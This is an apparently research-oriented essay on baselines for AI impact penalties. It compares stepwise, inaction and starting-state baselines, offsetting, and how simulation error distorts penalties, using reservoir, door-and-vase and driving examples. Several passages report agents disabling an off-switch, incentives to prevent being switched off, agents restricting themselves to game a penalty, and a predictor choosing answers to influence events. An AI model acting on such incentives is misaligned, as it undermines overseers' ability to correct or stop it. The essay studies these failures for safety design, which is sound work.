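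The red-light example involves a more serious harm. An agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B. It starts at rest in s₀ and accelerates into s₁, with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. The car keeps its speed by default, so a no-op in s₁ takes it through the light and into the pedestrian (s₂), then on down the road (s₃). To avoid this, the agent has to stop (s₄) and accelerate again (s₅). The stepwise baseline penalizes the first acceleration for the predicted collision, but the agent has to accelerate to reach B. Once it is in s₁, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent gets no penalty for driving on, and Vika notes that it would probably get one for braking. The inaction baseline compares everything with the parked car in s₀, so it gives the agent a reason to stop.

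Stuart Armstrong replied to the post that the example shows a need for more knowledge of meaning, such as knowing that killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Vika answered that the deviation measure should make that distinction, since a dead pedestrian removes more options than a pigeon in flight. The baseline has to give the agent an incentive to undo the delayed effect, but the stepwise baseline gives none, however large the effect.

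In a safety proof, the same defect can instead rule out harmless policies. Suppose the specification caps the deviation at every step, measured with the stepwise baseline and rollouts. The broken vase appears in the rollout as soon as the agent opens the door. If one broken vase exceeds the cap, the verifier must reject every policy that opens the door. This prevents the harm, but it also excludes a policy that opens the door for a harmless errand and always closes it again.

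Both uses also need a model that can produce the rollout. Vika points out that a partial environment model is enough, because it only has to predict what a no-op does in each state. Such a model can leave out the agent's other actions, but leaving out part of the world can hide delayed harms. If the model omits the wind, its rollout shows an intact vase behind an open door, and the agent receives no penalty for opening the door. Errors in the variables that the model does include can also grow along the rollout.

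### When offsetting is desirable

When the agent closes the door, it undoes an effect of its own earlier action. This is offsetting, which the stepwise baseline was introduced to remove. Vika concludes that designers face a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting.

Some arithmetic shows why the two are hard to separate. Let h be the last step of the episode, and let g be the number of vases broken by then. In a deterministic world, the effect of the action at step t, if the agent does nothing afterwards, is

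eₜ = g(sₕ⁽ᵗ⁾) − g(sₕ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

When these effects are added up over the episode, all the intermediate terms cancel:

e₁ + e₂ + … + eₕ = g(sₕ) − g(sₕ⁽⁰⁾)

The right-hand side is the final difference from the inaction baseline. A stepwise penalty that counts both gains and losses adds up the sizes of the individual effects, while a penalty based on the inaction baseline and applied at the end measures the size of their sum. The table shows both calculations for the door and for the vase on the conveyor belt.

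| Behaviour | Effect of first action | Effect of second action | Stepwise total | Final deviation from inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door, leave it open | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Open the door, close it | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Take the vase off the belt, leave it there | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the vase off the belt, put it back | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |

The penalties for the door and the belt are identical, but the designer wants the agent to undo its first action only at the door. The stepwise baseline handles only the belt correctly, and the inaction baseline only the door.

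A measure that counts only losses can tell the two cases apart, because saving a vase is not a loss, so it works well with the inaction baseline here. But in Krakovna and colleagues' tests on the off-switch board, agents using the inaction baseline disabled the switch whenever the measure counted only losses.

A human can tell the cases apart by the purpose of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, and letting wind into the house is not part of the task. It takes the vase off the belt to keep the vase intact. The starting-state baseline would avoid the trade-off, but it would give the agent an incentive to interfere with changes it did not cause.

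### Proposed ways out

Vika proposes returning to the inaction baseline, with all the offsetting it encourages, and using the task reward to keep the agent from undoing what the task achieved. The agent would be rewarded in every state where a task remains done, just as it is rewarded at each step for an intact vase. It would still have a reason to close the door, since doing so offsets the effect of opening it.

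Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a completed task can have side effects of its own. If the rescued vase stands in a fire exit, a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty for the intact vase may also outweigh the penalty for the blocked exit. Second, many tasks never end, such as the reservoir controller's task of supplying water every day. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after completing the task has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

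A measure that counts gains might reduce this last problem, as it did in Turner and colleagues' ablation. But the agent in that test could receive only one reward, for reaching its goal, and nobody has shown that the penalty would outweigh a reward at every further step.

For cases where the designer can't write such a reward, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives task reward. The comparison world then starts from the rewarded state and continues with no-ops. In the belt example, the agent is rewarded when it rescues the vase, so the new comparison world has the vase off the belt, and putting it back counts as a new change. In the shop example, the agent gets no reward until the end, so the comparison world remains the house with its door shut. The agent handles both cases correctly. The method still needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end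 of the episode, because otherwise the agent could escape the penalty for harm that hasn't happened yet.

The proposal assumes that rewards are rare and that the designer doesn't add small rewards for progress. If the agent receives a reward at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline. A reservoir controller rewarded for each day's supply would then again have no incentive to avert a harm it had set up on an earlier day.

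Naiff and Goel describe a compromise with a fixed window. The agent chooses a whole policy for the next τ steps, and the penalty compares the outcome with that of τ steps of inaction. An agent that opens and closes the door within the window has no net effect on the vase. But the agent can also offset the effects of its task within the window, and the penalty misses harm that appears after the window ends.

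They consider this acceptable because short-term offsetting is often desirable, while long-term offsetting can be dangerous because other people may have made decisions that rely on the old change. If years of releases have lowered the reservoir and someone has built on the exposed shore, an agent with the inaction baseline still has a reason to raise the water again. A window of a few days removes that incentive.

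*All's Well That Ends Well*, a 2022 paper, takes the idea of net impact further and proves that its total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. As Naiff and Goel describe the method, each step's penalty is the change in distance from the baseline, so returning to the baseline cancels the earlier penalties. With the inaction baseline, this gives the agent the right incentive in the door example. But it also lets an agent collect its reward for rescuing the vase, put the vase back and finish with no penalty, so the designer still has to protect the task's purpose in some other way.

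Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, to identify that purpose. When the task is to reach a goal state, its consequences are whatever that state directly causes. The baseline should stop the agent from undoing those consequences and let it offset everything else. Taking the vase off the belt causes it to survive, so the agent must not break it afterward. The door is already open before the agent arrives at the shop, and the arrival doesn't cause that, so the agent may close it. Only this one of these proposals draws the distinction directly, but it requires a correct graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem.

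Returning to the inaction baseline also makes training less convenient. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, which suits standard reinforcement learning, while the inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed. Vika suggests sampling one baseline state from the initial inaction rollout, or computing a single penalty at the start by simulating the agent's policy and the no-op policy side by side. The second method needs a model that predicts the results of all the agent's actions.

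### Actions that need a follow-up

Inaction rollouts can also exaggerate an action's effects. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent jumps, and the rollout assumes it takes no further action after takeoff. The agent therefore cannot prepare its landing, and the penalty reflects a fall it did not intend. In the door example, the agent is likewise penalized for a broken vase when it opens the door, even if it is about to close it.

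Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction in the agent's own rollout with another policy, such as the agent's current one. The comparison rollout would still use no-ops. The penalty for opening the door would then be 0 if the agent closes it next and 1 if it doesn't. With a measure that counts only losses, the total penalty is 0 for the policy of closing the door and 1 for the policy of leaving it open.

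This appears to solve the door problem, but only for an agent that keeps to its plan. Once the agent is outside, it has already received the penalty for opening the door. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, because the vase breaks in the comparison world too, and closing it takes an extra step. An agent that decides afresh at each step will therefore leave the door open, even though at the start it would have preferred to close it later.

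### Penalties that make an agent restrict itself

An agent whose earlier preferences conflict with its later ones in this way is called time-inconsistent, or dynamically inconsistent. Such an agent may give up reward to limit what it can do later. In a comment on Vika's post, Armstrong argued that the stepwise penalty makes agents time-inconsistent for a different reason, which does not depend on the rollout policy.

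In Armstrong's example, a robot moves on a grid and attainable utility measures its impact. The robot earns r for reaching a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, worth p, which the robot isn't trying to press. From n steps away, the auxiliary goal is worth pγⁿ, so any step towards or away from the red button changes that value and incurs a penalty. The robot starts seven steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red button. If the penalties along this route are simply added up, they come to 2p(γ³ − γ⁷). A 46-step detour stays well away from the red button, but the robot gets its reward much later.

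Now suppose the robot can block its own ability to move south for n turns, with n above 30, without losing any time. The red button lies to the south, so the robot could not reach it until the block ended. The robot incurs a single penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³) for the block. It can then take the direct route, which requires no southward moves, without further penalty, because walking past the red button no longer lets it press the button any sooner.

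Whether the robot does better by blocking itself depends on the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.9 and a block of 31 turns, its penalty is about 0.45p if it blocks itself and 0.50p if it walks past the button unblocked, so it prefers the block. With γ = 0.99 and the same block, the penalties are 0.22p and 0.08p, so it prefers to walk past unblocked. The example proves that the incentive can arise, but not that it usually will.

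Turner replied that the other baselines have the same fault, and the example confirms this. With either the starting-state or the inaction baseline, the comparison robot stays seven steps from the red button, so the real robot's penalty is p|γ⁷ − γⁿ| whenever it is n steps away. It can lower this penalty by ensuring that it can never reach the red button in fewer than seven turns. Turner added that such restrictions are sometimes welcome, since an agent might gain one specialised ability instead of general power.

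Armstrong later traced the inconsistency to the deviation measure. Attainable utility measures what the agent could achieve with the actions available to it, so the agent can change the result by removing some of those actions. If the measure depends only on the physical states being compared, the penalty works like an ordinary reward and the incentive to remove actions disappears. It can return if the state includes which actions still work, because the agent can then move to a state in which some of them don't. A penalty on the reservoir's level in centimetres doesn't depend on which actions still work, so the controller would gain nothing by jamming its own gates.

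## What counts as doing nothing?

At the reservoir, doing nothing has so far meant keeping the gates shut. A designer could also define it as leaving the dam to its former keeper, or as following the standard operating rule. Each definition gives a different no-action world, and a model has to include different things to simulate each one.

Suppose the keeper released 1.5 cm a day by hand before the AI arrived. The operating rule is to hold the level at 500 cm, and the farmers downstream expect the AI to release 1 cm a day.

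| Doing nothing means | Level on day 10 | What the model must contain |
|---|---|---|
| The AI never came on, so the keeper runs the gates | 505 cm | who would do the job without the AI, and how |
| The AI takes a no-op every day, so the gates stay shut | 520 cm | what the equipment does without commands, and how people react to the silence |
| The AI follows the operating rule | 500 cm | whatever the rule responds to |
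| The AI does what the farmers expect | 510 cm | people's beliefs about the AI |

An AI that releases 2 cm a day ends at 500 cm, so its deviation on the tenth day is from 0 to 20 cm, depending on how "doing nothing" is defined. This spread is not baseline error, because a perfect model would reproduce all four levels. A simulated baseline can be wrong only after the designer has decided which level it should match.

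### Never switched on

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015; dated 2017 by Lindner and colleagues) compares the world with one in which the AI never turned on. In its set-up, the AI starts only if a signal gets through a wire, and the wire runs through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The baseline is the world given that the signal failed. The comparison makes sense only if this failure has a probability above zero, which the gas ensures.

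To simulate this world, a model has to include the operators. People who install an AI usually have a job for it, and without it, someone else would do that job or nobody would. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the AI failed to start, the operators would probably doubt their estimates and try to switch it on again. The world without the AI would then soon become one in which the AI started a little late.

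Supposing that the signal failed is also different from learning that it failed. If storms occur on 10% of days, and the signal fails once in 1,000 attempts in calm weather and once in 100 during a storm, then the probability of a storm given a failure is about 53%. A baseline that conditions on the failure would include far too much rain, so the AI would appear to have lowered the reservoir. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but they mention that a causal supposition may be preferable. Their gas avoids the problem as long as whatever disturbs it is unrelated to the weather.

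### Falling silent

Most later work instead uses a no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues define as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. This is convenient because the model only has to accept one more action as input. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent can influence the environment just by being present. For example, a cleaning robot standing still in a corridor blocks people who could have passed if nobody had bought it. Armstrong and Levinstein would reduce this difference between an inactive agent and an absent one by sealing the AI in a box, so that nobody outside can see whether it is on.

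The designer also has to know what the equipment does without commands. The stepwise total of 20 cm for an AI that releases 2 cm a day assumes that the gates close whenever the controller is off. If they stay in their last position, only the first day's opening counts, because the gates would have stayed open on every later day anyway. The total for the same releases is then 2 cm.

People also react to silence. If the keeper notices after three days that no water is coming and goes back to releasing 1.5 cm a day, the level on the tenth day is 509.5 cm instead of 520 cm. A single day's silence would probably go unnoticed, so the stepwise baseline depends less on a model of the keeper than the inaction baseline does. Adding inaction rollouts to the stepwise baseline means simulating a long silence again, so the keeper's reaction has to be modeled after all.

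*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a similar problem with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. To discourage self-fulfilling prophecies, the design makes the oracle predict a world in which its users always see a blank screen. If those users routinely turn to a second oracle instead, the predictions describe a world shaped by the second oracle's answers, which makes them harder for the real users to interpret.

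### A default policy, or what people expected

A designer can avoid the silence by specifying a policy for the comparison world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting a stand-in inside the box, such as a person or a chatbot, which sends a message if the AI is off, so that the existence of a message no longer counts as impact. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, whose reference is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Kosoy uses this agent as a standard of performance, but using it as an impact baseline would require a model of that human's decisions.

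What the model must include depends on what the default policy responds to. Simulating the rule that holds the reservoir at 500 cm requires the inflow from the tributary, which the model leaves out. The simulated level is still right, because with no inflow the simulated controller holds 500 cm by releasing nothing. But the real controller would release 2 cm a day, so the model would give the wrong baseline for the river below the dam.

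Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has suggested comparing an agent's behaviour with what people expected it to do. Shah offered this as an account of what people would call impactful, not as a baseline for preventing catastrophes. The comparison requires a model of people's beliefs and of the world in which those beliefs come true, so it still needs a hypothetical. People may also have no single expectation. The farmers might expect 1 cm a day and still think, after a dry week with no releases, that they should have expected that.

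### The winding road

The no-op is a poor baseline for an agent that is driving. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. With the stepwise baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash.

A measure that also counts gains does worse. Suppose the baseline is a crash that changes 100 units of whatever the measure counts, one of which is the coffee. An agent that drives carefully and keeps the coffee in its cup differs from the baseline by 100 units. An agent that drives just as carefully but spills the coffee differs by 99, so spilling lowers the penalty. A safety specification with a cap of 50 units would reject both agents and accept one that crashes.

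The inaction baseline helps if the agent started the journey, since the car in the comparison is still in the garage. Lindner and colleagues note that it fails if the agent takes over from a human mid-journey, because the car is then already moving in the starting state. Naiff and Goel extend the stepwise problem to every task that is harmful to interrupt suddenly. These tasks include much of what people might want an automatic controller for, such as running a ventilator or a power grid.

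Shah's version of the example applies the baselines to everyone else on the road. With stepwise inaction, each driver's impact is measured against a world in which that driver has fallen unconscious at the wheel, so ordinary driving counts as a huge and continuous impact. With inaction from the start, the comparison is a world in which the other cars never left their garages. You could drive at 120 miles per hour on those empty roads, so other drivers have an impact on you just by preventing that. Only comparing with what people expected gives the intuitive result, that normal driving has almost no impact and falling asleep at the wheel has a large one.

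A designer could replace the no-op with a default such as following the road. The coffee then stays in its cup in the comparison world, and spilling it counts as one unit of deviation. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this, but add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a safe policy, but warn that this can take a long time and isn't always feasible. They think researchers must solve the problem before anyone uses impact penalties for continuous control.

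Waymo's (2026) "reference driver" shows how much such a policy can involve. It simulates how a careful and competent human updates beliefs as a situation develops, handles uncertainty about other people's intentions, and chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo uses it as a benchmark for behaviour in traffic conflicts, not as an impact baseline. To use it as a baseline, a designer would have to model all of this for driving, then build a separate model for the reservoir.

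A simpler default takes less work to specify but leaves more harm unpenalized. If the default car follows the road and ignores pedestrians, the agent gets no penalty for hitting a pedestrian the default car would also have hit. The designer can add rules about pedestrians, cyclists, and so on, but the deviation penalty was supposed to make such a list of harms unnecessary.

An easier option is a default that only has to end the task safely. In Holtman's emergency stop design, the agent takes a null action at every step after someone presses the button, but Holtman notes that a more advanced version could follow a prepared shutdown policy. For a car, this might mean slowing down and pulling over. This default would leave the coffee intact, but the penalty would count every metre driven beyond the stopping place as deviation.

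### What happens by default, or what ought to happen

These repairs make the comparison world safer, and Lindner and colleagues think it should be safe. They argue that the baseline should represent a policy that harms neither the environment nor the AI system itself. Commenting on Vika's post, adamShimi raised a similar point about the red-light example, that the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what should not, such as running over the pedestrian.

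Vika answered that the baseline describes what happens by default, because its role is to filter out effects the agent did not cause. If someone would have died even without the agent being deployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact. A designer usually needs human input specific to the environment to say what should happen, and impact measures are generally meant to avoid this. Turner raised the same objection, asking how one would know what should happen.

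The reservoir example supports Vika's position. If the designer decides the level should be 500 cm and uses that as the baseline, the AI has the same incentive to interfere as under the starting-state baseline. Using a desirable state as the baseline turns the penalty into a second task, because the AI then has a reason to correct any difference from the designer's ideal, even one it didn't cause.

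But Vika's argument applies better to an agent that was never deployed than to one that stops in the middle of a task. In the red-light example, the agent accelerated the car, so it caused the collision that follows by default. Vika's remedy was to return to the inaction baseline, which filters out only what the agent did not cause. When the agent takes over a car that is already moving, even that baseline contains a crash, and no default that only describes what would happen will protect the passengers. The designer then has to build some judgment about what ought to happen into either the baseline or the task reward.

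Two people in the same discussion suggested ways around this. adamShimi proposed comparing both the default outcome and the result of braking with the current state, since a death is a larger change than a stop. Turner liked the idea but warned that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because the agent is running in the current state and letting someone switch it off would count as a large change. Turner instead suggested training a "dumber" policy that captures what normally happens and using it in place of the no-op. The penalty would then limit how far a more capable agent departs from ordinary behaviour. Turner reported no experiment, and the baseline would include whatever harm the simpler policy normally does.

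### Editing a model to remove the agent's actions

After choosing a definition of doing nothing, the designer has to turn it into a simulated world. In Holtman's general method, the designer draws a diagram of the factual world, with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables depend on which, then copies the diagram and changes part of it. The changed copy defines the counterfactual world.

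Holtman's introductory example is a game in which the player adds the throws of a green die and a red die. The edited world is a copy in which the red die has a six on every face. If the green die lands the same way in both worlds, the score in the edited world is higher than the real score with probability 5/6. If the player throws the green die again in the edited world, the probability falls to 20/27, or about 0.74. A designer therefore has to specify which parts of the real world carry over, as well as which part changes.

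An agent's diagram has a node for each state and each action, and the designer edits it by replacing the actions with no-ops. The designer can only edit what the diagram contains. The reservoir model has nodes for the water level and the releases, so the designer can use it to represent shut gates. But it has no nodes for the keeper or the AI's switch. To represent the world in which the AI was never switched on, the designer must first add those nodes or else treat that world as identical to one with shut gates.

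Holtman points out that a learned model can fit every past observation perfectly without using the action at all, for instance by storing the state that followed each past state. If a designer replaces the action in such a model with a no-op, the prediction stays the same, so comparing the simulated no-action world with the predicted real one shows no impact whatever the agent does. According to Holtman, random exploration and a preference for compact models usually prevent learned models from ignoring the action.

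Even a model that responds correctly to actions can leave out what actually happened. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models that generate video of future traffic. In a typical case, another car comes out of a side street during a recording, and the task is to predict what the camera would have shown if the recording car had accelerated. The usual method gives the model the opening frames and the new action. Those frames do not show the other car, so the model often generates a plausible future without it.

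Causal theory instead uses three steps: infer the state of the world from everything observed, replace the action, and predict the result. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers in 186 cases by using a simulator to replay the same scene with a different action. On a scale where 0 matches a replay without the event and 1 matches the true replay, the usual method scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall, depending on the model and the measure. When they supplied evidence from the rest of the recording, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. This was an easy test because it covered about one second and the other vehicles followed a script. A ten-day reservoir simulation also has to include the storm that actually came on day six but leave out anything people did because of the AI's releases.

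### Hypotheticals without a probability

Instead of editing a diagram, one could ask a trained predictor what the world would be like without the AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but pursue no goals. It could answer hypothetical questions, including ones about a world in which its own output has no influence. But they warn that a hypothetical that contradicts the training data has no well-defined probability.

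The reason lies in the definition of conditional probability. For a possible baseline state b,

P(b | AI never on) = P(b and AI never on) / P(AI never on)

If the training data include a year of the AI's activity logs, a predictor that takes them as certain assigns the denominator a probability of zero. The numerator is then also zero, so the ratio is undefined. Training cannot determine the predictor's answer, because every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system could therefore choose its answers to influence events. They suggest that a second copy of the system check whether revealing an answer would cause harm. This check might stop a dangerous answer, but it would not produce a correct baseline.

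*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a similar example. If a model's training data runs up to 2022 and shows that no nuclear war took place in 2020, it is unclear how the model would respond to a question that assumes one did. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the same problem in robots. If two robots must each act as if the other were switched off, and they then meet, each has to find a complicated explanation for what it observes, and its behaviour is likely to become undefined. Their unstable gas makes the AI's absence possible before deployment, but it doesn't help a predictor whose data already show the AI operating.

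The three-step method avoids the contradiction by accepting the record as true, using it to infer background facts such as the rainfall, and only then replacing the action. A hand-written rule for the next state gives a result for the no-op even if the agent has never taken one, but that result can be a poor guess when nobody has observed the action. Holtman's oracle has this problem because the blank screen its predictions depend on never occurs naturally in its records.

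Holtman mentions two ways to get the missing evidence. An earlier design by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke sometimes actually withholds the answer, which supplies examples of the blank screen. Alternatively, the system could learn from occasions when users received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current one as a blank screen would. A dam's operators could similarly leave the gates shut for an occasional day and record what happens, but a driver cannot safely test the effect of letting go of the wheel on a winding road.

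## How large is the error under each baseline?

The dam's operators could find the reservoir model's error by leaving the gates shut for a day. The level would rise by 2 cm, but the model predicts no change. Nobody can run such a test for most no-action worlds, so the designer has to work out how much such an error could distort the penalty. No published experiment appears to have measured this distortion. A short derivation gives the worst case, and recent work on learned world models shows how quickly their errors grow in practice.

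### The basic bound

A measured comparison sets the observed state s against a simulated baseline b̂. If the deviation measure d is an ordinary distance, it obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. With b as the true baseline, this gives

d(s, b̂) ≤ d(s, b) + d(b, b̂)  
d(s, b) ≤ d(s, b̂) + d(b, b̂)

and therefore

|d(s, b̂) − d(s, b)| ≤ d(b, b̂)

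The right-hand side is the baseline error. A measured comparison can overstate or understate the agent's impact by up to that amount. The bound covers only the size of the deviation. In the heated room, that size was correct even though the direction was wrong.

Some deviation measures violate the inequality. If the penalty squares the distance and the simulated baseline is 20 cm too low, an agent with no impact gets a penalty of 400 instead of 0, and an agent that raised the level by 20 cm gets 1,600 instead of 400. The same baseline error adds 400 to the penalty in the first case and 1,200 in the second, where the true impact is larger.

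Attainable utility does obey the inequality, because it averages absolute differences. But the designer then has to express the baseline error in attainable utility as well. Even a 1 cm error in the water level changes the value of every auxiliary goal that needs electricity if it puts the simulated level just below a turbine's intake.

Relative reachability counts only losses, so the bound splits into two:

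d(s; b̂) − d(s; b) ≤ the average over all states y of max(R(b̂; y) − R(b; y), 0)  
d(s; b) − d(s; b̂) ≤ the average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(b̂; y), 0)

With a one-sided measure, the penalty can be too high by at most the reachability that the simulation wrongly adds to the no-action world, and too low by at most the reachability that it wrongly removes. In the room with two vases, an agent that breaks one vase should get a penalty of 1/2. If the model wrongly predicts that a draught would have broken the same vase anyway, the penalty is 0. If the model leaves out a real draught that breaks the vase while the agent stands still, the agent gets a penalty of 1/2 for doing nothing.

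These bounds assume that the designer calculates reachability and attainable utility correctly. If the same incomplete model also supplies those values, its errors in them add to the error bounded here.

### The starting state

The starting-state baseline needs no simulation, but it counts natural change as impact. Putting the true no-action state nₜ into the same inequality gives

|d(sₜ, s₀) − d(sₜ, nₜ)| ≤ d(s₀, nₜ)

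The right-hand side is the total change that would have happened without the agent. In the reservoir, this grows by 2 cm a day and reaches 20 cm on the tenth day.

Using the starting state as the baseline assumes that nothing would change without the agent. The error is therefore however much the world would have changed anyway, which doesn't depend on the quality of any model. If that change is small, a record of the starting state can be a better estimate of the no-action world than a long simulation.

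The reservoir model makes that forecast because it omits the tributary, so its simulated level stays at 500 cm for as long as the gates are shut. The simulated inaction baseline therefore matches the starting-state baseline on every day of the trial. If the designer chose inaction to avoid giving the AI a reason to interfere, omitting the tributary gives it that reason anyway.

### Inaction from the start

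The inaction baseline takes a simulation as long as the deployment, and each simulated step begins from the result of the step before. Let e be the largest error the model makes in one no-op. Let L be the sensitivity of the true world, meaning the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If the simulation is off by Eₜ after t steps, the next step can multiply that error by L and add a new error of e:

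Eₜ₊₁ ≤ L · Eₜ + e

The simulation starts from a recorded state, so E₀ is 0, and applying the rule repeatedly gives

Eₜ ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) = e(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the sum is simply t · e. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, derive this bound for learned models in general. With e at 0.1, it gives very different results for values of L that look similar:

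| Sensitivity L | After 1 step | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 5.7 | about 13,800 |

The simulation reaches this worst case when every error pushes in the same direction. This happens in the reservoir, where e is 2 cm, L is 1 and the error after ten days is exactly 20 cm. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) develops a similar bound and notes that it can be too pessimistic because it ignores errors that cancel. A forecast that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low would have a smaller error than the bound. If a model omits a steady influence, its errors don't cancel, because the omission pushes the forecast the same way every day. A model learned from records of the level would at least learn the average inflow, and its remaining errors would be more mixed in direction.

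Measured errors follow the formula's different regimes. Li and colleagues tested models of four simulated bodies that walk, run or hop. On a running "cheetah" driven mostly by a trained controller, MoSim, a model with built-in physics, had a mean squared error of 0.28 after one step, 1.8 after 16 steps and 11 after 100. By 200 steps its predictions had become numerically unstable. When the same body moved randomly, the error levelled off at about 0.32. *SmallWorlds* (2025) also found exponential growth for MoSim, but on a task with a spinning object the models' errors shrank over time, probably because the object came to rest.

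In *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026), a learned model of a power grid gave counts that were 1.6% too high after one step, 3.2% after five and 3.3% after ten, so its error had levelled off. The inaction baseline is therefore much safer in a world that settles when left alone than in one where small differences grow, and a designer cannot tell from the one-step error which case applies. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) ranked robot simulators by their error after 100 steps and found that one-step error predicted the ranking poorly and put the trained models in reverse order.

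A model can avoid compounding errors by predicting the end state without simulating the steps in between. Li and colleagues built such a model, which takes the starting state and the whole sequence of actions. Its squared error on the cheetah after 100 steps was 0.45, compared with 11 for MoSim. Much of the gain came from training on long predictions. When they trained an existing step-by-step model on sequences of up to 100 steps instead of three, its error on a simulated humanoid after 100 steps fell from 0.78 to 0.30.

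Direct prediction shifts the difficulty to learning, because a long stretch of behaviour is harder to learn than a single step. For an inaction baseline, the model would also need examples of long stretches in which the agent did nothing, and a working agent rarely provides them.

### Restarting from the observed state

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies for compounding error and concludes that none eliminates it. One is to return to observed evidence periodically instead of relying on a single long simulation. The stepwise inaction baseline does this at every step and simulates only one no-op, so its error is at most e, however long the agent has been running. If e is 0.1 and L is 1.1, its error at step 20 is at most 0.1, while the inaction baseline's error can reach 5.7.

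A penalty applied at every step adds up these errors. Over 20 steps, the stepwise total can be wrong by 2.0. The inaction total can be wrong by 43, because the inaction error grows over time.

Inaction rollouts lose much of this advantage. Suppose the penalty compares the two branches ten steps ahead. The branch from the current state starts from an observation and can be off by about 1.6 after ten simulated no-ops. The baseline branch has one more simulated step, the no-op that replaces the agent's last action, so it can be off by about 1.85. If the errors point in opposite directions, the comparison can be off by about 3.45, or 69 over 20 actions. But the two branches share a model, so many of their errors should point the same way.

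*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that rollout length did not affect its results as long as the rollout was long enough for the relevant events to happen. The agents had an exact model, so this result can't show how model error compounds over longer rollouts.

Choosing between the two inaction baselines therefore involves another trade-off. Krakovna and colleagues recommend inaction from the start for catching delayed harm, but errors have the longest time to grow in that simulation.

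### The reservoir under a measured comparison

An AI that releases r centimetres a day lowers the tenth-day level from 520 cm to 520 − 10r cm, so its true impact is 10r cm. The simulated no-action level is 500 cm, so a measured comparison gives

|(520 − 10r) − 500| = |20 − 10r|

If the AI keeps the gates shut, r is 0 and the penalty is 20, although the AI has had no impact. If it releases 2 cm a day, the penalty is 0, although the AI has lowered the reservoir by 20 cm. Both penalties are wrong by the full baseline error.

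The stepwise baseline gives the same totals. With the gates shut, the level ends each day 2 cm above the model's prediction, which adds up to 20 cm over the trial. If the agent releases 2 cm a day, the level ends each day where the model predicted it would be with the gates shut, so every daily penalty is 0. Restarting from the observed level each day keeps each error small, but it cannot help when the error is as large as the effect the penalty is meant to measure. An agent that minimises this penalty will release 2 cm a day whether or not anyone needs the water.

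### Comparing two simulations

The designer can remove this error without learning about the tributary. The designer runs the model twice, once with the AI's releases and once without them, and compares the predicted levels. The model predicts 500 − 10r cm with the releases and 500 cm without. Both predictions are 20 cm too low, so the error cancels and the difference between them is 10r cm, the true impact.

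| Daily release | True level on day 10 | True impact | Measured comparison | Simulated comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 520 cm | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 cm | 510 cm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 cm | 500 cm | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 cm | 490 cm | 30 | 10 | 30 |

The measured result for a release of 1 cm is right only by accident. The AI lowered the water by 10 cm but appears to have raised it by the same amount.

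To see why the error cancels, write δ(a) for the model's signed error after action a, which is its prediction minus the true next state. From the same observed state, and for a single variable, the two comparisons misstate the agent's effect by these amounts:

measured comparison: −δ(no-op)  
simulated comparison: δ(a) − δ(no-op)

If the model's error is the same after the action and after the no-op, the simulated comparison is exact. If the two errors are unrelated, it can be wrong by 2e, twice the limit for the measured comparison. Simulating both outcomes is therefore an improvement only when the errors are mostly shared.

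Two recent papers use the same cancellation for other purposes. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) proves that a constant error of any size shared by two policies cancels when a designer compares their values. It also predicts that the errors will cancel less well after long optimisation inside a fixed model, because the policies then visit increasingly different states. The 3% overcount in *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* did not disrupt the search because it shifted every candidate's score equally. The overcount would not cancel in a measured comparison, which would compare the inflated count with a real one and register the 3% as impact.

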